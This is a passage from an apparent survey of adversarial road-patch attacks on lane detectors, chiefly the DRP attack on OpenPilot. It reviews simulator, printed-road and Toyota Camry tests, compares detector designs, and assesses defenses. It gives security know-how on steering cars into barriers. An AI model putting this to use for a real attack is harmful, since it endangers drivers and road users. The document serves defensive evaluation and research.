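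They built two scenes. On the highway, the car drove at 65 mph in a 3.6-meter lane with a concrete barrier on its left. On the local road, it drove at 45 mph in a 2.7-meter lane, and a truck approached in the opposite lane. Each scene had one patch, 5.4 meters wide and 70 meters long, almost twice the length of the longest patch in the video tests. The car started from 18 positions, which combined two distances to the patch with nine sideways offsets, and the group repeated each start ten times. It hit the barrier or the truck in every run, after an average of 0.97 seconds on the highway and 1.36 seconds on the local road. Without the attack, its largest deviation averaged no more than 1.8 centimeters. (Ten repeats from 18 positions would make 180 runs per scene, while the paper's results table lists 100 out of 100.)

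The 18 starting positions add little variety because, in every run, OpenPilot steered the car to the middle of the lane before the patch took effect. On the highway, the largest deviation had a standard deviation of just 5 millimeters across runs. The 100% collision rate therefore covers only two patches on two roads, and the 80 video scenarios are better evidence of how often the attack works elsewhere. The simulator adds more realistic vehicle physics and objects that the car can hit.

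Simulation also lets researchers trace how an attack on the lane detector affects steering. In *WIP*, a work-in-progress paper for a 2021 workshop on vehicle security, Liang, Jiao and colleagues ran OpenPilot in LGSVL with a DRP patch and logged the output of each part. The detector's confidence in both lane lines fell sharply before the car reached the patch and before it began to deviate. When confidence falls, OpenPilot gives less weight to the lane lines and more to the driving path that the network predicts directly. This is sensible where the paint has worn off, but the patch had bent the predicted path too, so that path was also wrong. The car deviated by more than a meter and returned to its lane after the patch ended. It also left the lane when the stains were limited to 30% of the patch. At 10%, it stayed in the lane but drove less steadily.

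The confidence could serve as a warning signal, because it dropped early with effective patches but stayed almost level on clean roads and with ineffective patches. An image score computed only from the detected lines would not have revealed this drop.

Recent work more often uses other simulators, mostly for other kinds of attack. *AD²* uses CARLA, an open-source simulator of urban driving, to test attacks that disturb the camera image at set intervals. The researchers considered similar tests with a real vehicle too expensive and left them for later. MetaDrive is a lighter simulator that supplies maps, traffic and vehicle physics. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) pairs it with a generative model that turns each traffic situation into a realistic camera image, to test how driving models cope with dangerous maneuvers by other cars. This combination would be useful for testing road patches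 only if the generated images reproduced the stains faithfully from frame to frame.

### A printed road at 1:12 scale

Video overlays and simulators leave out printing, lighting and the camera's view of a physical patch. To include these, Sato and colleagues printed a bird's-eye picture of a road on sheets of paper, joined them into a long straight road and laid a printed patch on top. They mounted OpenPilot's dashcam on a tripod, at a height and distance that matched a Toyota RAV4 on a highway at 1:12 scale. At full size, the patch would have been 4.8 meters wide and 12 meters long.

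Because the camera was stationary, the group measured the steering angle that OpenPilot requested instead of a deviation. Without a patch, OpenPilot requested 0.9° to the right. With the printed patch, it requested 24.5° to the left, 4.7% more than the 23.4° obtained for this view during the patch's digital design. Sato and colleagues' project page gives 22.3° for the attacked case, which is about equally close to the design value.

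The group then varied the lighting and camera position. Under 12 lighting conditions, from 15 to 1,210 lux, the requested angle stayed between 20° and 25°, and it fell below 23° only in the two darkest. From 45 camera positions, corresponding to distances of 5 to 9 meters and almost the full width of the lane, it stayed between 23° and about 26°. The dashcam adjusts its exposure automatically, so most of the pictures the detector received were about equally bright. Sato and colleagues think this helped the attack.

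The experiment is good evidence that the stains still work after being printed on a commodity printer and captured by a real camera, but it covers much less of what happens outdoors. Its brightest setting matches midday on an overcast day, while direct sunlight exceeds 100,000 lux and adds glare and hard shadows. Paper is also smoother than asphalt, and a camera on a tripod doesn't have the vibration or motion blur of a moving one.

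A car also cannot turn its steering wheel to the requested angle at once. At 1.25° per frame, a 24.5° turn takes about 20 frames. The printed patch passed the test for single views, but an attack on a moving car depends on a series of views. With a 12-meter patch, the DRP attack succeeded in only 66% of the video scenarios, although the digital patch presumably also produced large steering angles in some frames of the failed scenarios.

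### Injected errors in a Toyota Camry

In *WIP*, a second paper from the 2021 workshop, Sato, Shen and colleagues describe the only DRP test with a full-size car. They installed OpenPilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and, instead of using a patch, replaced the lane detector's output with a sequence recorded during a simulated attack. The car drove at about 28 mph, the lowest speed at which OpenPilot would engage, on a rarely used dead-end road. Cardboard boxes just outside the lane stood in for barriers and oncoming vehicles. With the injected output, the car hit the boxes in all 10 trials, five times with its front and five with its side. In 10 trials without the injected output, it touched none of them.

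The aim was to find out whether the car's other safety functions would prevent a crash, which the simulator could not show because it did not include them. They did not:

- Lane departure warning stayed silent in every trial. It relies on the same lane detector, so it received the same false lines.
- Adaptive cruise control took no action, because there was no car ahead to follow.
- Forward collision warning sounded in five trials, on average 0.46 seconds before the collision.
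- Automatic emergency braking never triggered.

The first result follows from the system's design and should apply to any car that uses one detector for both steering and warning. The last result is less general. The group attributes it to Toyota's cautious settings, since according to the manual the brakes engage only when a collision is very likely. The boxes may also have contributed, because cardboard reflects radar poorly and the group concedes that they were smaller than the objects in the crash tests it took as a model, so a real truck might have triggered the brakes.

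Injection also prevents the car's movement from affecting the detector's errors. If a car turned too slowly in a real attack, its camera would capture the patch from a different angle, and the detector might find the lane correctly. In the Camry, the next false lines came from the recording regardless of where the car was. The trials show that a real car follows a particular series of wrong lane lines quickly enough to crash, but not that a patch on that road would have produced the series.

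The driver did not intervene in these trials. The group argues that an attentive driver would have little chance to intervene in a real attack, because the car leaves the lane only about one second after it starts to deviate. If moving the hands takes 0.75 seconds, the driver has 0.25 seconds to notice the problem. A driver who becomes suspicious of the stains from further away has more time.

The DRP experiments used different patches and different versions of OpenPilot, so they do not add up to one continuous test.

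| Test | Patch | What moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded video | Digital, 24 to 36 m | Motion model, at the road's speed limit | 97.5% to 100% success in 80 scenarios |
| LGSVL | Digital, 70 m | Simulated car, 45 and 65 mph | Collision in every run, two scenes |
| Miniature road | Printed, equivalent to 12 m | Nothing | 24.5° requested, 23.4° planned |
| Camry | None, output injected | Real car, 28 mph | 10 collisions in 10 trials |

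Nobody has tested the step between the miniature road and the Camry, in which a camera approaches a full-size printed patch at speed and the detector misreads frame after frame. Sato and colleagues say on their project page that they did not confirm the complete attack with a real vehicle, because OpenPilot's minimum speed made such a test unsafe and they had no private test track. They tested only one production system, OpenPilot, so their results don't show whether the same kind of patch would work on a Tesla or a Cadillac.

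### Physical patterns and moving vehicles

The Tesla experiments by Jing and colleagues are still the closest to a complete road test, because they combined real markings with the car's own cameras and steering software. The group described each candidate marking by its physical measurements, so the transfer from camera images to the road was fairly direct. However, the car's software dated from early 2018, and the markings were false lane lines. A DRP patch may be harder to transfer because it depends on many shades of gray across a large area.

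*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (2025) studied vehicle detection rather than lane detection. It tested printed posters that make a camera-based system detect vehicles that aren't there. Some posters had vivid patterns and others resembled the road surface. Lighting, reflections and inaccurate print colors largely determined whether the road-like posters worked, but affected the vivid ones less. DRP patches also resemble the road, so they could plausibly have the same weakness, although the miniature test found little sign of it under moderate light.

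Wrinkling or partly covering the posters usually only shifted the position of the detected object, and the researchers still counted the attack as effective. Position is the output that matters for a lane detector, so a shift could cancel the attack or strengthen it. The researchers did not test in rain or at night, when they expected both kinds of poster to work poorly.

Two physical tests from 2026 were closed-loop and used small or experimental platforms. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, a projector threw false lane lines onto the track of a small robot car. Each of the 10 trials had 5 seconds of normal driving followed by 8 seconds of attack. The steering command moved by 0.27 on average from its normal value, compared with 0.72 when the researchers overwrote the command directly. The car had no defense and drove at only 1 to 2 m/s, and its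 network predicts a single target point on the road instead of lane lines. The study gives no lateral deviation for the attack, so we can't tell whether the car would have left a lane.

*Beyond Crash* (2026) tested patches against a driving model that computes its path directly from the camera image. A phone screen displayed the patches to the vehicle's camera. Steering averaged 20.5° to the left with the left-turn patch and 13.1° to the right with the right-turn patch, and a third patch brought it back to nearly straight. The vehicle completed the attacker's planned sequence in both test environments. The result shows that an optimized pattern can control steering on a physical platform over many frames, despite camera noise and changing light. But a screen emits its own light, so it avoids the printing and reflection problems of a patch on asphalt.

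Connecting a simulator to a real vehicle is a cheaper intermediate step. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that passes control commands from CARLA to physical vehicles, so researchers can run the same test in software, with real control hardware, or with a whole vehicle. This would add real steering delays and tire grip to a test of a lane detector. If the camera images still came from CARLA, however, the test would not show how a printed patch appears in real camera images.

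### How far tests of defended cars have gone

The fullest closed-loop test of a defense against the DRP attack dates from 2021. Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*, built on the finding that confidence drops before the car deviates. Their system leaves OpenPilot's detector as it is and changes what happens when its confidence falls below a threshold:

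- It runs the network 20 times with random parts switched off and measures how much the answers differ. It adds the square of this spread to the square of the uncertainty that the network itself reports, which gives the total uncertainty: $\sigma_{\text{total}}^2 = \sigma_{\text{model}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{data}}^2$.
- It moves both detected lines inward by $\sigma_{\text{total}}$ and plans a path between them, relying more on the less uncertain line.
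- It uses the most confident detection from the last seven frames instead of the newest one.
- It brakes.

Jiao and colleagues tested the system on recorded video and in the LGSVL simulator. On video of a straight highway at 20 m/s, the undefended car deviated by more than 1.5 meters, and the defense reduced the deviation by about 67%. In LGSVL, with patches in different positions and with different amounts of staining, the undefended car deviated by 0.8 to 1.2 meters and the defended one by 0.1 to 0.4 meters.

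The video test isolates the effect of the changed path and steering, because the recorded speed was fixed and braking could not contribute to the reduction in deviation. In LGSVL the car could also slow down, and deviation shrinks with the square of the speed, so some of the larger reductions there, up to 91%, may come from braking. A deviation of 0.4 meters is within the highway limit of 0.735 meters but beyond the local-road limit of 0.285 meters. The seven stored frames cover only 0.35 seconds, much less time than the car needs to cross a long patch, so they can only delay the attack.

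The defense's drawbacks are less clear. Without an attack, the defended car stayed in the middle of the lane on the recorded highway. Jiao and colleagues do not report how often the defense would brake on ordinary roads, where worn paint or glare could also lower the detector's confidence. They also report no adaptive attack, in which the patches would be designed to keep that confidence high.

Neither test could reveal delays from the defense's extra computation. With 20 extra runs of the network, the system processes about 20 frames per second, which only just matches the camera's rate. A slower computer in a car would start to miss frames, but a simulator that waits for each frame hides any delay. In the robot-car study, running the attack computation on the car's own processor raised the time per frame about 35-fold and cut the frame rate by 68.5%. A defense with heavy computation could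 slow the steering loop in the same way.

*Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) tests a different kind of defense, for cars that combine several sensors to navigate and use lane detection to check their position. The researchers averaged the false lane lines' deviations across 40 DRP drives and added the result to the lane detections in other recorded drives. The car never even straddled a lane line. This is encouraging for cars with a second source of position, but averaging smooths out the strongest attacks. As in the Camry, the false lines also came from a script that did not respond to the car's movement.

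Sato and colleagues tested their five input transformations only on recorded video. As of December 2026, no published test appears to have tried a defended lane detector on a full-size physical road patch, in either a moving or a stationary car. A stationary test would be far easier because it needs no minimum speed, and a parked car could record the detected lines at a series of distances, with the defense on and off. It would still require a closed road and, for the 36-meter patch, about 190 square meters of printed material.

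## Lane detector designs compared under attack

Almost every DRP test described so far attacked a single detector, the one in OpenPilot. If some designs are much harder to mislead than others, a carmaker could gain protection just by choosing one of them. In 2021, Sato and Chen attacked the same four TuSimple-trained detectors they later used to test their driving measures: SCNN (segmentation), UltraFast (row-wise classification), PolyLaneNet (curve fitting) and LaneATT (anchors). They connected each one to OpenPilot's steering software.

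### One attack objective for four designs

The original DRP objective bends OpenPilot's driving path as seen from above, but these four detectors return lane lines in the driver's view. Sato and Chen therefore optimized the expected road center, the average sideways position of all detected lines, weighted by their probabilities. If a detector places two equally probable lines at 0.3 and 0.7 of the image width, the expected center is 0.5. A patch that shifts both lines right by 0.1 raises it to 0.6, and the car steers right. The attacker maximizes this value, averaged over all attacked frames, to push the car right and minimizes it to push the car left.

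For SCNN and UltraFast, the formula is

$$\frac{1}{L\,H}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{W} i\,P^{\,l}_{ij}$$

Here $P^{\,l}_{ij}$ is the probability that line $l$ passes through column $i$ of row $j$, in a map of $W$ columns and $H$ rows with $L$ possible lines. For PolyLaneNet, the formula averages the positions of the detected curves at a set of heights. For LaneATT, it multiplies the average position of each shifted anchor by the anchor's probability and adds up the results.

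The attack objective differs between designs. A segmentation model scores every pixel separately, so the probabilities in a row need not add up to 1. As printed, the segmentation formula gives a lower value when the model stops detecting a line, even if no line has moved left. The anchor formula has the same property, but the polynomial formula doesn't. An attack to the left can therefore score well against segmentation and anchor models by erasing lines, which may not turn the car left.

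Sato and Chen used this objective in three attacks. The white-box DRP attack follows the detector's gradients. The black-box DRP attack estimates the gradients from the detector's outputs, using 100 trial patches in each of 200 rounds. The third attack is also black-box but much simpler. It draws one line on the road and searches for the best position and width over 200 rounds.

The image test covered 30 TuSimple clips, each attacked once to the left and once to the right, for a total of 60 scenarios. The driving test used 20 highway recordings from comma2k19 in the same way, for 40 scenarios. The table reports targeted success rates based on the highway limit of 0.735 meters within 2.5 seconds.

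| Detector | Accuracy, benign | Accuracy, white-box DRP | Accuracy, black-box DRP | Accuracy, drawn line | Success, white-box DRP | Success, black-box DRP | Success, drawn line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 94% | 51% | 87% | 78% | 78% | 53% | 90% |
| SCNN | 89% | 58% | 86% | 72% | 78% | 43% | 58% |
| UltraFast | 87% | 36% | 83% | 58% | 75% | 50% | 83% |
| PolyLaneNet | 72% | 53% | 65% | 68% | 48% | 25% | 30% |

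PolyLaneNet has the lowest attack success rate in every column of driving results, although it is the least accurate detector on ordinary roads. LaneATT is the most accurate on those roads, but a single drawn line pushed the car off course in 90% of its drives.

### Are the two rankings opposite?

Sato and Chen call the driving results "totally the opposite" of the image results. That is roughly right for LaneATT and PolyLaneNet, which largely swap places. But across three attacks and two image scores (accuracy and F1), the order of all four detectors is the complete reverse of their order by targeted success in only one of six comparisons, F1 under the black-box DRP attack. With drawn lines, UltraFast does badly on both measures, and F1 puts the three detectors other than LaneATT in the same order as the driving test does.

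The two rankings also come from different datasets, because Sato and Chen measured accuracy on TuSimple and driving on comma2k19, where the patch was 5.4 meters wide instead of 3.6. In their 2022 paper, both measures come from the same 100 attacked clips, and the rankings mostly agree. LaneATT has the lowest accuracy (51%) and the largest average deviation (0.72 meters), and SCNN, UltraFast and LaneATT come in the same order on both measures. The exception is PolyLaneNet, which has the second-lowest accuracy (59%) but the smallest deviation (0.38 meters).

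The 2021 ranking is limited by its small sample of 40 scenarios, each of which accounts for 2.5 percentage points of a model's failure rate. Under the white-box attack, LaneATT and SCNN failed in 31 scenarios and UltraFast in 30, so there is no meaningful order among those three. PolyLaneNet failed in 19, which probably reflects a real difference. If the scenarios were independent, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate would be about 33% to 62%, compared with about 62% to 88% for LaneATT and SCNN. But each recording is shared by two scenarios, so the 40 scenarios provide less information than 40 separate drives would.

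Without an attack, PolyLaneNet's failure rate was 5%, compared with 20% for LaneATT, 25% for UltraFast and 30% for SCNN. The attack success rate excludes steady drift, but a detector that already steers erratically on this footage may be easier to attack. Part of PolyLaneNet's advantage could be that it steers more steadily on these highways.

The paper gives two untargeted success rates (deviation to either side) for UltraFast under the black-box DRP attack, 48% in the results table and 93% in the transfer figure, so one of them is wrong. The figure in Sato and Chen's 2022 workshop version also shows 48%, but the targeted rate is still 50%, and the untargeted rate cannot be lower because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. UltraFast is almost as robust as PolyLaneNet on this measure if the rate is 48%, but the worst of the four detectors if it is 93%.

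The workshop version leaves out the comparison with image scores and adds an observation about commercial systems. Tesla's Model S uses segmentation and OpenPilot uses curve fitting, and these two designs resisted drawn lines best. Sato and Chen suspect that the companies chose them carefully, but two systems are little evidence for this. Curve fitting also needs little computing power, which is reason enough to use it on OpenPilot's phone-like hardware.

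### Straight anchors and straight roads

Sato and Chen offer two explanations for LaneATT's weakness against drawn lines. The first is that LaneATT starts from straight anchors, which a straight false line closely matches. The second is that LaneATT was trained on TuSimple, whose images are brighter and have more contrast than comma2k19 images, so it may have learned to expect lane lines that stand out just as clearly. A freshly drawn line might then look more like a lane line than the real paint does.

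UltraFast and SCNN both divide the image into small units and classify them, but attacks using drawn lines succeeded against UltraFast in 83% of scenarios and against SCNN in 58%. In the workshop version, Sato and Chen suggest, without having tested it, that UltraFast relies more on local features, while SCNN may also use the wider scene, for example that lane lines run roughly parallel.

PolyLaneNet's advantage may arise because curve-fitting models are biased toward straight lines and the test roads were mostly straight highways. In that respect, it resembles the hypothetical detector that always reports a straight lane. The driving test couldn't measure how much this bias hurts performance on winding roads.

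In the 2022 paper, Sato and Chen did further training on comma2k19 clips, which partly separates the effect of design from that of training data. They trained for 10 epochs (passes through the training set), using OpenPilot's own detections as labels, and then repeated the DRP attack. The table gives the average largest deviation in meters.

| Detector | Benign, before | Benign, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after |
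|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| UltraFast | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| PolyLaneNet | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| LaneATT | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

After the extra training, PolyLaneNet's accuracy in ordinary driving rose from 78% to 93%, the largest improvement of any detector, but its lead under attack disappeared. Sato and Chen still describe it as the most robust, although SCNN's deviation is now slightly smaller. Much of PolyLaneNet's resistance therefore seems to have come from how poorly it fitted this footage. LaneATT also drove better after the training but stayed just as vulnerable, so unfamiliar footage is a less likely cause of its weakness against DRP patches. Sato and Chen did not repeat the drawn-line attack, so the explanation based on straight anchors remains untested.

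A proper test would vary only the form of the output. The published detectors also differ in other ways, such as the network that extracts image features, which has 18 layers in UltraFast and 34 in LaneATT. A researcher could attach each of the four output designs to the same feature extractor and train every combination on two sets of images, one with mostly straight roads and one with many curves. Several training runs per combination would show how much the results vary by chance. If polynomial output still resisted patches on curved test roads after training on many curves, the design would explain its resistance. The training data would be the cause if all four designs instead became more alike in their resistance. To test the anchor explanation directly, the researcher could add curved anchors to LaneATT and see whether straight drawn lines lose their effect.

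### Patches made for another detector

An attacker may not know which detector a car uses. Sato and Chen therefore tried each attack on all four detectors, including the three they hadn't optimized it for. They report only untargeted rates for these tests. White-box DRP patches succeeded in 91% of cases on average against the detector they were made for and in 83% against the other three.

Some detectors were more vulnerable to an attack designed for another detector than to the one designed for them. The next table compares the untargeted success rate of each detector's own attack with the highest rate among all four attacks on that detector.

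| Detector | White-box DRP, own | White-box DRP, highest | Drawn line, own | Drawn line, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaneATT | 98% | 98% | 95% | 95% |
| SCNN | 98% | 98% | 70% | 83% |
| UltraFast | 90% | 93% | 93% | 93% |
| PolyLaneNet | 78% | 88% | 48% | 90% |

Lines optimized on LaneATT pushed PolyLaneNet off course in 90% of scenarios, almost twice the rate of lines optimized on PolyLaneNet itself. The search on PolyLaneNet therefore evidently missed effective lines. Longer searching might not fix this. When Sato and Chen doubled the number of rounds for the black-box DRP attack on PolyLaneNet, targeted success rose only from 25% to 27.5%. A low success rate can therefore mean either that the detector is robust or that it is hard to optimize against. Under the strongest available attack, PolyLaneNet is still slightly more robust than the other detectors to the DRP attack, but SCNN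 is the most robust to drawn lines.

The untargeted rates may also exaggerate how precisely the patches steer the car. Under the black-box DRP attack, 88% of LaneATT's drives exceeded the limit, but only 53% did so on the chosen side, or about 60% of the successes. The share was similar for SCNN (57%) and PolyLaneNet (58%). If a patch only unsettled the steering, about half of the cars would drift to the chosen side by chance. The origin of the patch made little difference either. PolyLaneNet exceeded the limit in 38% of drives with black-box patches from each of the other three detectors. Drives over a patch with random stains would show how much of the effect is unsettled steering, but the published results include none. White-box patches clearly do steer the car, at least for the other three detectors, where 80% or more of the successes were on the chosen side.

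Results from a related task suggest that a patch made to fool one network won't necessarily fool another. *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues, 2025) optimized patches against seven networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, sky and so on. Each network's score was the mean overlap between predicted and true areas, where 1 is perfect. A patch made for one of the networks, BiSeNetV2, cut its score from 0.68 to 0.30. Patches made for other networks changed no score by more than about 0.003.

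The contrast is probably due largely to the test conditions. Shekhar and colleagues used patches that covered about 2% of the image, and their score averages over the whole scene, so a small local error barely affects it. A 36-meter road patch lies between the lines a lane detector has to find, and a modest error can change the steering. Sato and Chen's detectors were also trained on the same data, which may have led them to make similar mistakes.

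### Four segmentation models in MetaDrive

Differences between detectors of the same design can be just as large. In *Highway Hijackers*, Blazevic, Toch and Basic used the MetaDrive simulator to test four segmentation models (ResNet-50, ERFNet, RESA and SCNN), all trained on the CULane dataset. The software fitted a curve to each detected line, measured how far the lane's center was from the image's center, and steered by a fixed amount to correct the difference. If it found no lanes, it braked.

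The researchers first pasted the patch into the camera image at a fixed position, which requires access to the camera feed. This attack succeeded in 95% to 100% of scenarios. For the more realistic version, they placed the patch on the simulated road, so that its apparent size and position changed as the car approached. They had optimized it for only one frame of an earlier drive. Success then ranged from 21% to 98%:

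| Model | Attack success | Lateral deviation, benign | Lateral deviation, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98% | 0.20 m | 0.00 m |
| RESA | 67% | 0.22 m | 1.64 m |
| SCNN | 48% | 0.01 m | 0.06 m |
| ERFNet | 21% | 0.05 m | 2.71 m |

ResNet-50 has the highest success rate but no deviation because Blazevic and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the car left the road or if the detector failed to find two lane lines for most of the last 20 simulation steps. Every successful attack on ResNet-50 and SCNN ended with a stopped car. Stopping in traffic is also dangerous, but it is a different failure from swerving, and it depends on the braking rule. Another lane-centering system might warn the driver or keep following the last known path. Judged only by whether the patch steered the car out of its lane, ResNet-50 and SCNN were the most robust of the four detectors.

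Blazevic and colleagues suspect that ERFNet relies more on where in the image a pattern appears, so a patch optimized for one frame stops working as the car moves. A patch optimized over many frames, as in the DRP attack, might remove that advantage. The comparison is also uneven, since SCNN's patch had 250 rounds of optimization and the others had 500. The researchers left out every scenario that a model couldn't complete without an attack, so the models didn't all face the same roads.

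Attack success rates vary more within the segmentation design (21% to 98%) than between the four designs under Sato and Chen's white-box attack (48% to 78%). The two studies define success differently, so their rates aren't directly comparable. Still, a detector's use of segmentation is, by itself, a poor guide to how it will respond to a patch.

### Newer networks

Recent lane detectors still mistake false lines for real ones. *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024, revised 2026) tested bright stripes of sunlight inside a shadow, searching for stripe shapes that misled three detectors at once: CLRerNet, which adjusts a set of initial lines much as LaneATT does, and the segmentation models HybridNets and TwinLiteNet. Stripes fooled all three when they were about as wide as real lane lines, longer than 10 meters and nearly parallel to the road.

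CLRerNet and TwinLiteNet were vulnerable to stripes placed across much of the lane, while HybridNets was misled mostly by stripes close to the center line or the curb. TwinLiteNet, a segmentation model, was about as easy to mislead as the anchor-like CLRerNet, which weakens the idea that straight anchors are the main reason false lines work.

The same stripes misled OpenPilot 0.9.5, which the search had not used. In the CARLA simulator, attacks with 35-meter stripes succeeded in 93% of tests on average. The attack needed two parallel stripes, which looked like a complete lane. With only one, OpenPilot went back to the real line or the curb. In a closed-area test, a Honda Civic running OpenPilot followed two stripes out of its marked lane and into cardboard barriers. That lane was only 1.6 meters wide, less than half the width of a highway lane, so the test doesn't show how easily the car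 would leave a normal one.

These results concern false lines, which are easier to make than a DRP patch and work differently. Other recent tests are even less similar to the DRP attack. The attacks on CLRNet, the predecessor of CLRerNet, in *Safety2Drive* (2025) add digital noise to the camera image. Chen and colleagues used injected errors instead of patches to attack OpenPilot 0.9.7, and recorded accidents in all attacked runs when no other safety function intervened.

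The evidence on transformers, networks in which every part of the image can influence every other, comes from related tasks. Shekhar and colleagues tested one transformer, SegFormer, and a patch made for it cut its score from 0.81 to 0.45, a larger drop than for any other model except BiSeNetV2. In *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, road-like posters misled six object detectors, which covered several kinds of output, including the query-based kind common in transformers. Neither result suggests that a transformer's design would make it resistant to road patches.

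Online map construction is closer to lane detection. Its networks combine images from several cameras into a map of lane dividers, road edges and crossings. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* describes a bias that resembles PolyLaneNet's. Without any attack, the transformer-based model MapTR drew about a third of 100 forks, merges and similar scenes as if both sides of the road had the same shape. A printed patch at the roadside made this worse and raised the share of scenes in which a planner could not reach all of its goals from 27% to 44%. Attacks designed on MapTR also worked on a second model, VectorMapNet, where they raised this share by up to 15 percentage points.

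A preference for common road shapes can protect a detector on a straight highway but give an attacker a weakness to exploit at a fork. The researchers attribute this preference to the training data, in which only about a fifth of the scenes are asymmetric, and to the network's structure and output format. Extra training on asymmetric scenes helped only partly, which fits their view that the data is not the only cause.

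The 2021 ranking doesn't include driving models that compute a path without returning lane lines, but some of these models share features with the detectors it ranks. *Off the Rails* (Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues, 2026) attacked four planners that score a fixed set of candidate paths, much as LaneATT scores its anchors, and follow the best one. When two candidates have similar scores, a small change in the image can switch the choice from a safe path to a dangerous one. Faint noise in the front camera's image led to collisions in 26% to 51% of scenarios, depending on the planner. The study placed its physical-style patches on other vehicles, so it doesn't measure the effect of a road patch.

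The software around the network can matter more than the network's design. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested patches in CARLA against three complete driving systems, NEAT, TCP and Rails. Patches meant to stop the car often worked across systems, but patches meant to steer it also had to overcome other safeguards. For example, NEAT and TCP steer toward the next GPS waypoint if the network's path points too far away from it. The paper found that such rules can override the network's output when an attack has misled it. A lane-centering system without a planned route can't use this safeguard because it has no waypoints.

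The older ranking is therefore a weak basis for choosing a detector today. PolyLaneNet lost its lead after further training and, for drawn lines, also under an attack made against LaneATT. LaneATT's poor result was more consistent, with the largest deviation under DRP patches both before and after the extra training, but it comes from only one anchor-based model. A carmaker would have to test the exact network it plans to sell, with its own training data and steering software, using patches optimized on that network and on several other detectors.

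## Compressing, blurring and adding noise to the camera image

If a lane detector is vulnerable to road patches, a carmaker can try changing the image before it reaches the network. The system then computes $f_\theta(g(I))$ instead of $f_\theta(I)$, where $g$ is the input transformation. This requires no retraining and works with any detector, so a software update could add it to cars already on the road.

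The idea comes from image classification. *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017) argues that adversarial noise has a particular structure, so an operation that disturbs this structure might undo the attack. It tests five operations, including rounding colors to 3 bits and JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100. Sato and colleagues tested a partly different set against the DRP attack: bit-depth reduction, JPEG compression, median blurring, Gaussian noise and reconstruction by an autoencoder. They knew of no earlier work that had tried such defenses on a lane detector.

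### What each transformation removes

A camera image normally stores each color channel in 8 bits, as one of 256 levels. Bit-depth reduction rounds it to fewer. With 3 bits there are eight levels, about 36 apart:

$$g(x) = \frac{255}{7}\,\mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{7x}{255}\right)$$

Rounding changes gray values of 100 and 102 to 109, so a perturbation of two levels disappears. A stain that brightens the asphalt from 60 to 110 now brightens it from 73 to 109, so it loses about a quarter of its contrast but remains clearly visible. Rounding can also make an invisible difference obvious. The values 90 and 92 lie on either side of a rounding boundary, so they become 73 and 109.

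JPEG compression cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth gradients to fine stripes. It then rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size. The steps are larger for fine patterns, which people hardly notice. At quality 50, this rounding erases one-pixel stripes that alternate between brightness values of 100 and 102. If the edge of a stain splits a block into halves of 60 and 110, the strongest pattern has a value of about 181 and a step size of 11, so rounding barely changes it.

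Median blurring replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighborhood. If eight of nine pixels are 100 and one is 250, the median is 100 and the average is 117. The filter erases details that fill less than half of its window and largely preserves bigger ones, including their edges.

Gaussian noise is a random number drawn separately for each pixel from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. It makes a pattern harder to pick out but doesn't remove it. Networks combine many pixels, so the noise partly averages out. With $\sigma$ at 13 gray levels, the average of 100 pixels is off by only about 1.3, so a stain of 50 levels still stands out, while a perturbation of two levels barely does. The noise also averages out over time, because new noise in every frame pushes the steering in random directions, while a patch pushes it the same way 20 times a second.

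An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a smaller set of numbers and rebuilds the image from them. After training on ordinary photographs, it should fail to reproduce patterns that never occur in them. But road photographs contain dirt and repairs, so an autoencoder trained on them has probably learned to reproduce stains.

DRP patches change some pixels much more than the faint noise that these methods target. In the main tests, the largest change to a pixel was about 51 gray levels at all three stain brightness settings, while the average change across the patch was about 5, 8 and 18 gray levels. Coarse rounding would therefore alter much of the fainter staining but leave the strongest stains. The DRP optimizer also blurs the patch while designing it, to prepare it for an imperfect camera, so a finished patch should depend little on details that blurring removes.

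### Lane lines can disappear before the patch does

A defense for a lane detector has to preserve the lane lines, and distant lines are among the smallest things in the picture. With the 1,000-pixel camera from the earlier examples, a line 12 centimeters wide is 12 pixels wide at 10 meters, 3 at 40 meters and 2 at 60. A 5-by-5 median window erases an upright stripe two pixels wide because the stripe fills only 10 of the window's 25 pixels. A 20-by-20 window erases stripes narrower than 10 pixels, so it removes the line everywhere beyond 12 meters. A stain one meter wide and three meters long that starts 12 meters away is 20 pixels tall and at least 67 wide, so most of it survives the larger window.

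Heavy compression has the same bias. At JPEG quality 1, all step sizes in the standard quantization table reach their maximum of 255. Apart from changing the block's average brightness, a line one pixel wide then leaves a trace only if it is about 92 gray levels brighter than the asphalt, while a stain that fills half the block needs a difference of only 35.

Rounding colors removes marks with low contrast, whatever their size. This should favor fresh paint, since every DRP stain has to be darker than the lane lines. But rounding can erase worn paint. If the paint has faded to a pixel value of 120 on asphalt of 100, 3-bit rounding maps both to 109 and the line disappears, while the stain from the earlier example remains.

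Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured a similar loss at long range in OpenPilot's network. They put attack patterns on the car ahead and measured the error in the network's estimate of the car's distance. One defense they tested, randomization, randomly resizes the image, pads it or adds noise to it. Within 20 meters, it cut the average error under the strongest attack from 34.5 to 5.0 meters. Between 60 and 80 meters, it increased the error, from an overestimate of 8.5 meters to an underestimate of 21 meters.

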